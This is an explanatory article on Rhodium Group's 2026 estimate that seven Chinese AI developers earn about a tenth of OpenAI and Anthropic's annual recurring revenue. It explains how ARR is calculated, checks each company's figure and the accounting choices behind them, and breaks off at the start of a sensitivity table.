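# Rhodium Group's September 2026 estimate that Chinese AI developers earn a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn

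## What Rhodium Group reported and who the companies are

In September 2026 the American research firm Rhodium Group estimated that China's main developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models together earn about a tenth of what the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. A model is the trained software behind a chatbot, a coding assistant or a video generator. iFeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) put the combined figure for seven Chinese developers at $10.7 billion. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gave figures of $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. All of these figures are annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve rather than the total earned over a year.

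Rhodium Group published the estimate on 17 September in *Examining China's AI Financing*, a report mostly about where Chinese AI firms get the money to expand and how long they can keep getting it. The firm studies China's economy and policy for governments, company leaders and institutional investors, which partly explains why the report is largely about cash flow and borrowing. Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright wrote it. Tian is a research analyst who builds datasets and indicators of stress in China's financial system, according to her Rhodium Group profile. Wright has long led the firm's research on China's financial markets.

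Tian and Wright's starting point was a gap in attention. Investors had argued at length over whether the American boom in data centres could pay for itself, and Anthropic's expected initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public) was about to renew that argument. Hardly anyone had looked at the Chinese side. The report's main conclusions, in plain words, are these:

1. China is building much less than the United States. Its spending on AI infrastructure runs at 15 to 20 percent of the American level, even though Tian and Wright expect it to double in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027.
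2. Money holds China back as well as chips. AI revenue falls far short of what the firms plan to spend. The hyperscalers, companies such as Alibaba and Tencent that run very large cloud data centres, can cover some of the gap from older businesses like online shopping, but those depend on Chinese households, whose spending is slowing.
3. Chinese AI firms raise money by selling shares and borrowing from banks. They have not yet turned to the bond market, as the American giants have.
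4. Their revenue and profitability still look far behind those of their American peers, so further growth probably depends on the mood of the stock market. If the state steps in harder, the authors expect its money to go to chips and not to frontier labs, the companies whose main business is developing the most capable models.

The one-tenth figure is evidence about whether Chinese developers could cover their costs with revenue from customers. It does not measure whose models are better or have more users.

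Rhodium Group's report uses different sets of companies for its spending and revenue figures. For spending, it surveyed 13 firms: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, three state telecom operators, the labs Zhipu and MiniMax, and four independent data centre operators. It describes all 13 as listed, though Huawei is a private company. The revenue comparison uses seven model developers, and only Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax are in both sets. Tencent and Baidu also build models but are not among the seven.

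### The companies in the comparison

ByteDance, Alibaba and Kuaishou are big internet companies for which AI models are a fast-growing sideline. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is privately held. Its assistant, Doubao, is China's most-used AI app and had 100 million daily users over the New Year holiday in February, Fortune (2026) reported. Alibaba is an e-commerce company listed in New York and Hong Kong that also runs a large cloud business and develops the Qwen models. Kuaishou is a short-video company listed in Hong Kong, and Rhodium counts it because of its video-generation model, Kling. Kling brought in 1.04 billion yuan in 2025, or 0.7 percent of Kuaishou's revenue, according to Caixin's *Kuaishou Ramps Up AI Commercialization as Kling Revenue Hits $150 Million* (2026).

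Z.ai and MiniMax are standalone AI labs that listed in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026. Z.ai, which is based in Beijing and makes the GLM models, was formerly called Zhipu AI, and much coverage still uses that name. When the two went public, Z.ai got 85 percent of its revenue from installing models on the premises of companies and institutions, while MiniMax got 71 percent from consumer apps, including the companion chatbot Talkie, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). Listed companies have to publish accounts, and because these two do little besides AI, their accounts give outsiders the clearest view of what it costs to run a Chinese lab.

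Moonshot AI and DeepSeek were still private start-ups when the report appeared. Moonshot, also from Beijing, makes the Kimi models. It unveiled the latest, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and had to stop taking new subscribers within three days because demand exceeded its computing capacity, Scientific American reported. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, was founded in 2023 and initially funded by High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. By September it was preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology firms, and was about to appoint its first chief financial officer, according to China Money Network.

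The American companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both were private in September 2026, and neither is backed by a shopping site or a video app. Anthropic has far fewer users than OpenAI but charges them more. Its core customers are software developers and professional teams, and more than 500 customers each spend over $1 million a year, according to PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today's Top AI Platforms*.

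### How a model developer earns money

A few weeks after Rhodium's estimate, the American research institute Epoch AI published its own study of the Chinese developers' income. According to 张 (Zhang) in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, Epoch sorted that income into five streams: consumer apps, sales of model access to programmers, custom work for businesses and governments, licence fees, and any income AI adds to a group's existing business.

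The simplest arrangement is a subscription, where a user pays a monthly fee to use a chatbot or coding tool up to some limit. ChatGPT Plus starts at $20 a month, and Z.ai's chatbot costs about 79 yuan, or roughly $12 at the exchange rate implied by Rhodium's figures.

Programmers and companies more often buy through an API (application programming interface), the channel through which one piece of software sends requests to a model and gets answers back. Here the customer pays for quantity, and the unit is the token, a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Prices come per million tokens, usually with one rate for what the customer sends in and a higher one for what the model writes. Forkast gives two input prices that show the arithmetic: $5.00 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $0.14 for DeepSeek's V4 Flash. A 3,000-word document is about 4,000 tokens.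 Sending it to GPT-5.5 costs two cents, and sending it to V4 Flash costs about a twentieth of one cent. These are tiny sums, and a developer that lives on them needs an enormous number of requests. (The pair only illustrates the billing. The two models are not equals, so it says little about whether one is good value.)

Model-as-a-service, or MaaS, describes the same kind of sale from the cloud company's side. The company runs models on its own cloud and charges customers for access. Z.ai has its own MaaS platform, BigModel.cn, which had more than 4 million registered users by March 2026. The company selling access need not be the one that made the model. By Z.ai's own account in MBI Deep Dives' *AI Economics in the East*, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all added Z.ai's GLM-5 to their platforms within 24 hours of its release. Z.ai presents this as proof of its reach. It does show that, but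 it also means customers can get GLM-5 from Z.ai's much larger rivals.

In custom installation, the developer adapts a model for one client and sets it up on that client's machines. This suits banks, ministries and state-owned firms that want to keep their data in-house. Z.ai, for example, worked with a municipal investment group in Hangzhou on models for public transport, flood control and the upkeep of roads and bridges. Such work fell from 73.7 percent of Z.ai's revenue in 2025 to 13.5 percent in the first half of 2026, as 张 reported from the Epoch study. Z.ai deliberately shifted towards cloud and API sales because each custom contract brings its own delivery and maintenance costs, so the hundredth client is not much cheaper to serve than the tenth.

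Talkie's advertisements supplied 20.9 percent of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Big groups can earn from AI less directly. ByteDance has given Doubao away since its launch and earns from API sales and from tying the app into its other products, according to AI Frontiers' *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*, which puts the going consumer price in China at zero. Doubao may well be worth a lot to ByteDance if it keeps people inside the company's apps, but that value would not be reported as AI revenue.

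Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* draws a common contrast between overseas developers, who earn their money from subscriptions and API payments, and Chinese developers, who rely on cloud platforms, project contracts and the sale of computing. That seems about right for 2025, but it quickly became outdated, at least for Z.ai, which has largely moved away from project contracts and by early 2026 had 242,000 developers paying for its coding plan.

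### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. They are stored in files, and anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, which means they don't release the models' files. Customers can use a closed model only through servers that the developer runs or has authorised, so the developer sets the price and takes at least a share of every sale.

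Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines an open-weight model as one whose developer publishes the files, so that anyone may download the model, run it on their own computers, study it and modify it. The developer can still sell subscriptions and API access, and most do, but others can sell access too. A company can run the model on its own machines and pay the developer nothing, or buy access from a cloud provider that has downloaded the same files. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) highlights Rhodium's point that the cloud provider usually owes the developer no licence fee either. Moonshot, for example, was preparing to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which would let other companies serve the model, in the same month that it was turning subscribers away for lack of capacity.

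Stanford HAI describes openness as a gradient, with models that nobody outside the developer can use at one end and models that are free to download, under licences of varying strictness, towards the other. For K3, Moonshot requires any company that sells models as a service and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate commercial agreement. Fully open-source releases include the training code and data as well as the weights, although the press often calls a model "open-source" when only its weights are available.

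The split between open and closed models also doesn't exactly match the split between China and the United States. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all built their reputations on open weights. ByteDance, which earns more from AI than any of them, has kept most of its models closed, as Fortune noted. This is only weak evidence that closed weights help with revenue, since ByteDance also has a vast existing audience to sell to.

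### How the finding spread

CNBC, the American business channel, quickly reported the comparison, and most people learned of it through CNBC rather than Rhodium. China Money Network's 18 September version summarizes an *International Business Times* article about CNBC's story. Finance.ua's *Усі китайські ШІ-компанії разом заробляють у 10 разів менше за OpenAI* said that all of China's AI companies together earn ten times less than OpenAI, although the estimate covers only seven developers. Chinese outlets gave more detail. iFeng published the spending and valuation figures on 21 September, and in October Huxiu asked why investors pay more for a dollar of Moonshot's revenue than for a dollar of OpenAI's.

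In October the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns, also reported that six leading Chinese developers had a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. InoSMI's Russian translation, *Дар всему человечеству* (2026), gave the article a new headline about China breaking a greedy American monopoly. The article was based on a study by Epoch AI, not Rhodium, and that study leaves out Kuaishou. Press accounts of the two studies give the same figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, so Epoch AI's estimate adds less support to Rhodium's than an independent one would.

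The Russian state agency Sputnik gave the least careful account. In the headline of *消费者新闻与商业频道：美国人工智能公司的收入是中国竞争对手的数十倍* (2026), it changed ten times to "dozens of times", although the article correctly quoted the figure of 10 percent. It also presented the Chinese companies' ARR as income they had earned in 2025. That is a very large error for a company like Z.ai, whose ARR rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, according to iFeng.

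## Annual recurring revenue and how it differs from revenue in the accounts

Sputnik mistook a rate for a total, as if a car doing 100 kilometres an hour must already have travelled 100 kilometres. The formula for the rate is short:

ARR = revenue in the latest month × 12

A developer that took in $10 million in August has an ARR of $120 million, whatever it earned in July.

OpenAI and Anthropic use slight variants of this calculation. OpenAI multiplies its revenue over a recent four weeks by 13, The Information reported. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a month of subscription fees times 12, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. With $5 billion of usage fees and $1.33 billion of subscription fees, that would come to $65 billion plus $16 billion, or $81 billion. (The split is invented, but $81 billion is what Anthropic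 reported for 31 October.) The four-week window is a sensible refinement because calendar months vary in length. March is three days longer than February, so a firm with steady daily sales would see its ARR rise by 11 percent in March if it used calendar months.

### Accounts, contracts and targets

Recognized revenue is the income a company books for a past period, once it has delivered what the customer paid for. Someone who pays $240 in January for a year's access to a chatbot adds $20 to recognized revenue each month. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's recognized revenue for 2025 as $4.585 billion. Anthropic said its run rate at the end of that year was about $9 billion, in an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who has tracked these figures on his blog. The run rate was higher because Anthropic was selling far more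 in December than it had in January.

The word "recurring" comes from subscription software. A software firm with 1,000 customers on annual contracts of $1,200 would have an ARR of $1.2 million. It would leave out setup fees, one-off projects and anything else that customers had not committed to buy again. AI developers have kept the name but mostly annualize whatever they sold last month, and the difference is large. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted business that it had not yet delivered. Its run rate had passed $47 billion the month before.

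Companies also choose which sales to annualize. Z.ai discloses ARR only for its model-as-a-service platform. China AI Map's *Revenue & ARR* (2026) points out that this leaves out its installations on clients' own machines, many of which may be one-off jobs. Some firms annualize recent orders (bookings) instead of revenue, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

Targets are also often confused with ARR. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was $13.1 billion, and it expected about $30 billion for all of 2026, according to a passage from The Information quoted in Parekh's *AI*. Its ARR in February 2026 was $25 billion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes the $40 billion in Rhodium's comparison as a level that OpenAI said it was on track to exceed, so OpenAI may not have reached it yet. Anthropic's $65 billion is firmer, because Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate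 tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) cites a source who said the run rate had already passed that level by the end of July. The $100 billion also cited for Anthropic is a projection for the end of 2026.

### Why fast-growing companies use it

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, 3.7 times its revenue for the whole of 2025. At an annual rate, that was almost 15 times the revenue in its last full-year accounts, so those accounts were a poor guide to the size of the business that autumn. Accounts also come out late. Anthropic first published its second-quarter revenue on 26 October, nearly four months after the quarter ended, in the prospectus for its share sale.

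A steady business has little need for ARR, since last year's revenue is a decent guide to this year's. But when a company grows several-fold a year, its latest month's revenue is a much better guide to its present size than an average that includes months when it was much smaller. For private companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, ARR is often the only revenue figure outsiders have.

### MiniMax: $233 million or $800 million?

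MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million for the half-year, or about $233 million a year when doubled. The research firm Sacra estimates MiniMax's ARR for August at $800 million, almost three and a half times as much.

Both can be right. Suppose MiniMax earned $8 million in January and its revenue then grew by 35 percent every month:

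| Month of 2026 | Revenue ($ million) | ARR ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 8.0 | 96 |
| February | 10.8 | 130 |
| March | 14.6 | 175 |
| April | 19.7 | 236 |
| May | 26.6 | 319 |
| June | 35.9 | 430 |
| July | 48.4 | 581 |
| August | 65.4 | 785 |

With a single steady growth rate, revenue for the first six months adds up to $115.5 million and August's ARR is $785 million, both within 2 percent of the published figures. Nearly two thirds of the gap between annualized half-year revenue and August's ARR comes from growth in July and August, which the half-year accounts don't cover. The rest comes from averaging, because a half-year total gives January's $8 million the same weight as June's $36 million.

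The invented series also roughly fits MiniMax's own statements. The company put its ARR above $150 million in February, and in late May it said the figure had more than doubled since then. But Sacra's estimate of $400 million of ARR by April, or $33 million a month, doesn't fit. If sales didn't fall afterwards, April to June would have brought in $100 million, leaving under $17 million of first-half revenue for the first quarter. An ARR of $100 million in January and $150 million in February implies about $21 million for those two months. Either the April estimate is too high or it annualizes something other than recognized revenue, such as orders or payments in advance.

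If MiniMax's growth stopped in August, its ARR would stay at $785 million, and it would earn that amount over the next twelve months. ARR is therefore what a company will earn in the coming year if its revenue stays flat. Even then, the accounts for calendar 2026 would show only about $491 million, because monthly revenue was lower earlier in the year. If revenue instead fell by 10 percent a month after August, the next twelve months would bring in about $422 million, a little over half of August's ARR.

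MiniMax's revenue for the second half of 2026 offers a way to test the $800 million August figure. If the figure is accurate and sales merely held steady afterwards, that revenue should be about $375 million or a little more, over three times the first-half total.

The gap between ARR and the accounts depends only on growth. If revenue grows by a fixed proportion *r* each month, then

ARR ÷ revenue of the past twelve months = 12*r* ÷ [(1 + *r*) × (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻¹²)]

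If a company's revenue grows by 35 percent a month for a year, its ARR at the end is 3.2 times its revenue for that year. The ratio is 1.6 at 10 percent a month and 1.3 at 5 percent, and it approaches 1 as growth approaches zero. Comparing companies by ARR therefore favours the fastest-growing one, and in Rhodium's comparison this can favour the Chinese side. Anthropic's recognized revenue for the first half of 2026 was 140 times MiniMax's, but its ARR in July was only about 81 times MiniMax's in August.

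### When the latest month is a bad guide

Most of these companies can only assume that their revenue will recur. Kahn reports that usage fees from business customers supplied about $13.1 billion, or roughly 80 percent, of Anthropic's first-half revenue, and many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. MiniMax has moved toward the same kind of revenue. Its sales to developers and businesses, which grew partly because customers made more API calls, rose from 30.3 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 63.4 percent a year later.

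Customers may stay even if they are free to leave. The number paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, and Ehsan reasonably takes this as a sign that the revenue could hold up. But *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that five customers still supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At that share, each of the five would account for an average of more than $3 billion of a $65 billion run rate, about twice Z.ai's entire ARR.

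Multiplying a month's revenue by twelve also magnifies one-off spending. Willison repeats an anonymous story, first reported by Axios, about a company that forgot to set usage limits for its staff and spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Annualized, that spending becomes $6 billion, more than half the combined ARR of the seven Chinese developers. The story is second-hand, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. Anthropic's own disclosures provide a better-documented example. Nolan reports that the company estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, and its run rate can include such revenue. On $65 billion, that share would be $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion.

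A discount or a popular launch has the same effect if it brings in customers who stay for only a month. A price cut can also make a recent figure out of date immediately. On 30 July OpenAI cut the API price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, according to Huxiu. Calculating ARR from July's revenue would mean assuming a year of sales at the old price, but OpenAI would need five times the usage to earn the same amount from that model's API at the new price.

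Annual recurring revenue can also understate a company's yearly revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions claims that business use dips in the third quarter. If it does, a figure from late July would be a little low.

### Figures from different months

Rhodium annualized the latest monthly revenue it had for each Chinese company, and those months ranged from March to August 2026. The difference in dates would hardly matter for mature companies, but if a firm's revenue grows 35 percent a month, its March figure is less than a quarter of its August figure.

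Z.ai grew faster than that. Its platform's ARR was about $250 million in March, according to China AI Map, and $1.6 billion in August. Using the March figure would lower the Chinese total from $10.7 billion to $9.35 billion and the Chinese share from 10.2 percent to 8.9 percent. So stale figures probably make the Chinese total too low, and measuring every company in August would probably put the share somewhat above a tenth. How far above depends mostly on the age of the figures for the largest companies.

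The American figures also change. Using Anthropic's $81 billion for October and keeping every other figure the same lowers the Chinese share to 8.8 percent. "A tenth" is a fair description of late summer 2026, but a more precise figure would be meaningless.

### Gross and net sales through cloud partners

Many companies buy Claude or GPT models through a cloud provider, which keeps part of the price. A developer that books such sales gross counts the whole price as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. One that books them net counts only what it receives.

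Under American accounting rules, whether a company records the full value of a sale or only its share depends on whether it is the principal or an agent. The principal is roughly the party that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service. Anthropic considers itself the principal and records the full amount. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, so OpenAI records only its 20 percent share. A $100 sale through a cloud partner therefore adds $100 to Anthropic's revenue, while a $100 sale on Azure adds $20 to OpenAI's.

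However, OpenAI reports its revenue before deducting the 20 percent it pays Microsoft, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods both comply with the rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

Booking cloud sales net would cut Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10 percent, a source familiar with its finances told Axios. If so, the cloud companies keep something like 12 to 20 percent of those sales, since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces. OpenAI's figure is more sensitive to the accounting method because it leaves out four fifths of each Azure sale. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that counting those sales gross would have added up to $8 billion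 to OpenAI's run rate in the spring. The run rate had been about $25 billion in February.

For the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, all this matters. In April it could plausibly have decided which of them was bigger. It matters much less for the comparison with China:

| Method | OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Share of the seven Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | $105 billion | 10.2% |
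| Anthropic cut by 6–10%, to net | $98.5–101.1 billion | 10.6–10.9% |
| OpenAI raised by $8 billion, to gross | $113 billion | 9.5% |

The $8 billion figure dates from when OpenAI was smaller. If the adjustment grew in proportion to the company, it would be nearly $13 billion on a run rate of $40 billion, and the Chinese share would be 9.1 percent. The share stays close to a tenth in every version of the calculation. But these adjustments don't change the Chinese figures, and Chinese companies may have made similar choices about how to count sales they share with partners.

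### Checking ARR against the accounts

The companies have criticized each other's figures. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, argued in an internal memo that Anthropic's treatment of its deals with Amazon and Google inflated its run rate. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* quotes her claim that OpenAI's metrics came closer to the standards a public company must meet, and doubts it. The article also says private companies' methods are so opaque that anyone can attack the resulting figures. Albergotti adds that leaked figures rarely match what companies report once they go public. The writer Ed Zitron was extremely sceptical when Anthropic announced a $30 billion run rate in April.

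Willison defended the figures, arguing that Anthropic had included them in its fundraising announcements and that lying to investors who had just invested $65 billion would be securities fraud. The company also knew that a prospectus would soon reveal the real numbers.

The prospectus and its amendments have since made it possible to check:

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's recognized revenue | The same times four | Run rates reported for dates in or near the quarter |
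|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion (12 February), $19 billion (end of February), $30 billion (6 April) |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | $30 billion (6 April), $47 billion (May) |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | $65 billion (end of July), $71 billion (30 September, calculated by Ehsan) |

In every quarter, annualized revenue from the accounts falls within the range of the run rates. Zitron's doubts about the $30 billion look mistaken, and Albergotti's rule has at least one exception. According to Augment, Anthropic had projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, and the actual figure was higher. The two measures in the table also converge as growth slows. The run rate was almost 60 percent above annualized first-quarter revenue at the start of April, but only about 5 percent above annualized third-quarter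 revenue at the end of September.

That is good evidence for how Anthropic calculates its ARR, but not for the ARR of a Chinese start-up when the figure comes from a leak or an outside estimate. The mismatch in Sacra's April figure for MiniMax is enough reason to treat such figures with caution. The filing also doesn't resolve the dispute over gross and net revenue, because the recognized revenue in it is gross too.

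Anthropic tells investors that its run rate is neither a forecast nor a substitute for revenue under accounting rules, and that it relies on internal data no outsider has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It also warns that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

Accounts can show what a company earned, from which kinds of sale and at what cost, but they are much less useful for predicting the next year's revenue. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) used the prospectus to estimate that Anthropic's revenue next year would be about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, and about $193 billion at the slowest of eight growth rates it had measured. The run rate that Anthropic reported twelve days later would produce $81 billion in a year without further growth, which makes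 the lower estimate look pessimistic.

There is less to check the Chinese developers' ARR against, and MiniMax's half-year figures are unaudited. Moonshot has applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Huxiu. A prospectus may eventually allow the same check on Moonshot's ARR.

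## The estimate for each company and how the tenth is reached

Rhodium's headline comes from one division:

$10.7 billion ÷ $105 billion = 10.2 percent

There is good evidence for both parts of the $105 billion. The $10.7 billion has seven parts, and the evidence for them is very uneven, ranging from a listed company's own disclosure to a remainder found by subtracting the other six parts from the total. The table gives the figures as iFeng, Huxiu and China Money Network relayed them. Where the month for a company is unclear, the table uses "March–August", the period from which Rhodium took its Chinese figures.

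| Company | ARR ($ billion) | Month of 2026 | What the figure rests on | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 | July | Estimate for a private company | Weak |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | August | Model access sold on its cloud | Moderate |
| Z.ai | 1.6 (or 1.8) | August | Company disclosure for its model-as-a-service platform | Good |
| Moonshot | 1.0 | March–August | Press reports, no public accounts | Weak |
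| MiniMax | 0.8 | August | Outside estimate that roughly fits the half-year accounts | Moderate |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | March–August | Press reports, no public accounts | Weak |
| Kuaishou | about 0.4 | March–August | Remainder | Weak |
| **Seven Chinese developers** | **10.7** | | | |
| Anthropic | 65 | End of July | Press reports that fit the later prospectus | Good |
| OpenAI | 40 | August | Press reports | Moderate |
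| **Two American developers** | **105** | | | |

Each $1.05 billion of Chinese revenue equals one percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, so an error in the estimate for one of the small companies hardly changes the result. ByteDance and Alibaba account for 60 percent of the Chinese total. The four specialist labs (Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek) together earn $3.9 billion, or 3.7 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

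### ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance's figure matters most and is among the hardest to trust. iFeng puts the company's ARR in July at about $4 billion. But 张 reports that ByteDance recently raised its 2026 target for model-as-a-service sales, also to $4 billion. It is odd that an ARR and a calendar-year total are the same.

Both could still be right. An ARR of $4 billion means sales of $333 million in July. ByteDance would have to average that much every month to reach $4 billion for the calendar year, and the early months of 2026 almost certainly brought in much less, because its model-as-a-service revenue for all of 2025 was only about $221 million. Suppose sales grew at a constant monthly rate from $30 million in January, an invented figure, to $333 million in July. The first seven months would bring in about $950 million, and ByteDance would need another $3.05 billion by the end of December.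 That would take growth of about 21 percent a month, less than half the earlier pace, so a company that had just reached an ARR of $4 billion could sensibly set that amount as its target for the year.

Alternatively, someone may have mistaken the target for ARR. The July date counts against this, since a target for a whole year wouldn't be tied to a single month. But ByteDance is private, so outsiders can't check the figure against its accounts.

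It is unclear what Alibaba's $2.4 billion covers. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate*, which uses the same figure for ByteDance, says the amounts for Alibaba and ByteDance also include cloud computing and related businesses, but 张 says those amounts mainly reflect model-as-a-service revenue.

张 must be right about Alibaba. According to 张, Alibaba's AI cloud and computing services earned $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $28 billion a year, so the $2.4 billion figure can't include all of that business. The ByteDance figure also seems to cover only model access, because it closely matches the target for that business.

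A wider definition would roughly double Alibaba's figure. China AI Map counts AI revenue across the company's platform and puts its run rate at about $4.9 billion, but warns that such figures aren't directly comparable with a lab's own ARR. The $2.4 billion estimate is reasonable for the narrower range of revenue it covers.

### Z.ai's three figures

Different accounts of the same research give Z.ai's ARR as $1.0 billion, $1.6 billion and $1.8 billion. The lowest figure, which Sputnik gives in its retelling of CNBC's story, is probably a mistake. Sputnik leaves Moonshot, whose ARR is $1.0 billion, out of its list of companies, so it most likely attached Moonshot's figure to Z.ai.

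Rhodium's $1.6 billion figure is the August ARR of Z.ai's model-as-a-service platform, according to Huxiu. China Money Network, summarizing CNBC's account, says Z.ai gave investors a figure of $1.8 billion.

The extra $200 million probably doesn't come from Z.ai's installations on clients' own machines, which its published ARR leaves out. Fortune reports that Z.ai's revenue for 2025 was 724 million yuan, or $104.8 million. Installations supplied 73.7 percent of that, about $77 million. They would have to earn more than two and a half times as much to fill the gap, at a time when Z.ai was deliberately moving away from them.

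A slightly later date for the $1.8 billion figure explains the difference better. Z.ai's ARR grew by an average of about 45 percent a month between March and August, and at that pace it would go from $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion in about ten days. Huxiu also reports that Z.ai raised $5 billion on 13 September, and a company raising that much has a reason to give investors its newest number. If so, both figures are correct. The $1.6 billion figure then belongs in a total of August figures, and a total that used $1.8 billion would need later figures for the other companies too.

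### The smaller companies

Little public evidence supports the $1 billion figure for Moonshot. China AI Map lists the company's April ARR as above $200 million. If the $1 billion is an August figure, Moonshot's revenue grew roughly fivefold in four months, or about 50 percent a month. That is fast but not implausible, since Z.ai grew almost as fast and Moonshot was turning subscribers away in July. Rhodium's valuation multiple of about 50 matches a $50 billion valuation divided by $1 billion of ARR, which confirms that Rhodium used the figure but not that it is correct.

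MiniMax has published more, including half-year accounts that are compatible with an August ARR of $800 million but don't prove it. Its reported growth also fits if read literally. iFeng and Huxiu both write that MiniMax's ARR grew "by about four times", and Huxiu dates the growth from February to August. Growth by four times means that ARR reached five times its starting level. MiniMax put its ARR above $150 million in February. Five times $150 million is $750 million, close to the estimate, whereas four times would be only $600 million.

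Growth in usage also makes a large rise in MiniMax's revenue believable. Huxiu reports that customers used 20 times as many tokens on the company's models in July as in January. Even a rise from $100 million of ARR in January to $800 million in August is only an eightfold increase, so the average token was bringing in less than half as much as at the start of the year.

The estimates differ most for DeepSeek, which Rhodium puts at $500 million and Epoch AI at about $1 billion. Rhodium's unrounded figure may be lower. China Money Network gives DeepSeek's reported valuation as $74 billion and its multiple as 163, which imply an ARR of about $454 million if Rhodium used that valuation.

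Timing could account for the whole difference. Epoch's count is for September. Rhodium's estimate of DeepSeek's profit margin is for July, and its revenue figure may well come from about the same time. If so, DeepSeek's revenue would have had to grow by about 41 percent a month to double by September, slightly slower than Z.ai's. Epoch and Rhodium may also have relied on different informants. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, and a prospectus for the listing could settle the matter.

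That leaves Kuaishou's video generator, Kling. The six other Chinese figures add up to $10.3 billion if Z.ai's is $1.6 billion, which leaves about $400 million of the $10.7 billion total for Kling. If Z.ai's is $1.8 billion, Kling's would be $200 million. Kling earned about $150 million in 2025, and either amount is plausible for a young product. But small rounding differences in the other figures change the result considerably. If ByteDance's "about $4 billion" were really $3.9 billion, Kling's $400 million would become $500 million.

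### OpenAI and Anthropic

Both American figures seem to come from the *Financial Times*. 0dev's *Anthropic and OpenAI Financial Growth Revealed Amid Shifting AI Model Adoption* says the newspaper reported that Anthropic reached $65 billion in July and that OpenAI passed $40 billion after launching GPT-5.6. 0dev is an obscure site, but You and Bye (2026) give matching figures in *An update on AI’s most important number*, an Epoch AI newsletter of 27 August, which puts OpenAI at "over $40 billion" and the two companies together at $105 billion.

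Axios had said that OpenAI was on track to exceed $40 billion. You and Bye's wording is firmer. If they are right, the true American total was a little above $105 billion and the Chinese share a little below 10.2 percent.

The American total also fits an analysis from earlier in the year. According to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, The Information found that 34 leading AI start-ups were earning close to $80 billion a year and that Anthropic and OpenAI took 89 percent of it, or about $71 billion. You and Bye put the two companies at around $55 billion at the end of March, so $71 billion would be consistent with growth from there to $105 billion.

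The American figures are still imprecise. In February, OpenAI's ARR was a little over $25 billion based on its latest four weeks of revenue. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026) reports that it would have been around $30 billion if OpenAI had annualized only its best recent week. The difference is larger than ByteDance's entire ARR.

### How far the share could move

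The next table changes the doubtful Chinese figures one at a time and keeps the American total at $105 billion. Halving ByteDance's figure is a guess at how large an error there might be. The remaining changes use figures from other sources.

| Change | Chinese total ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
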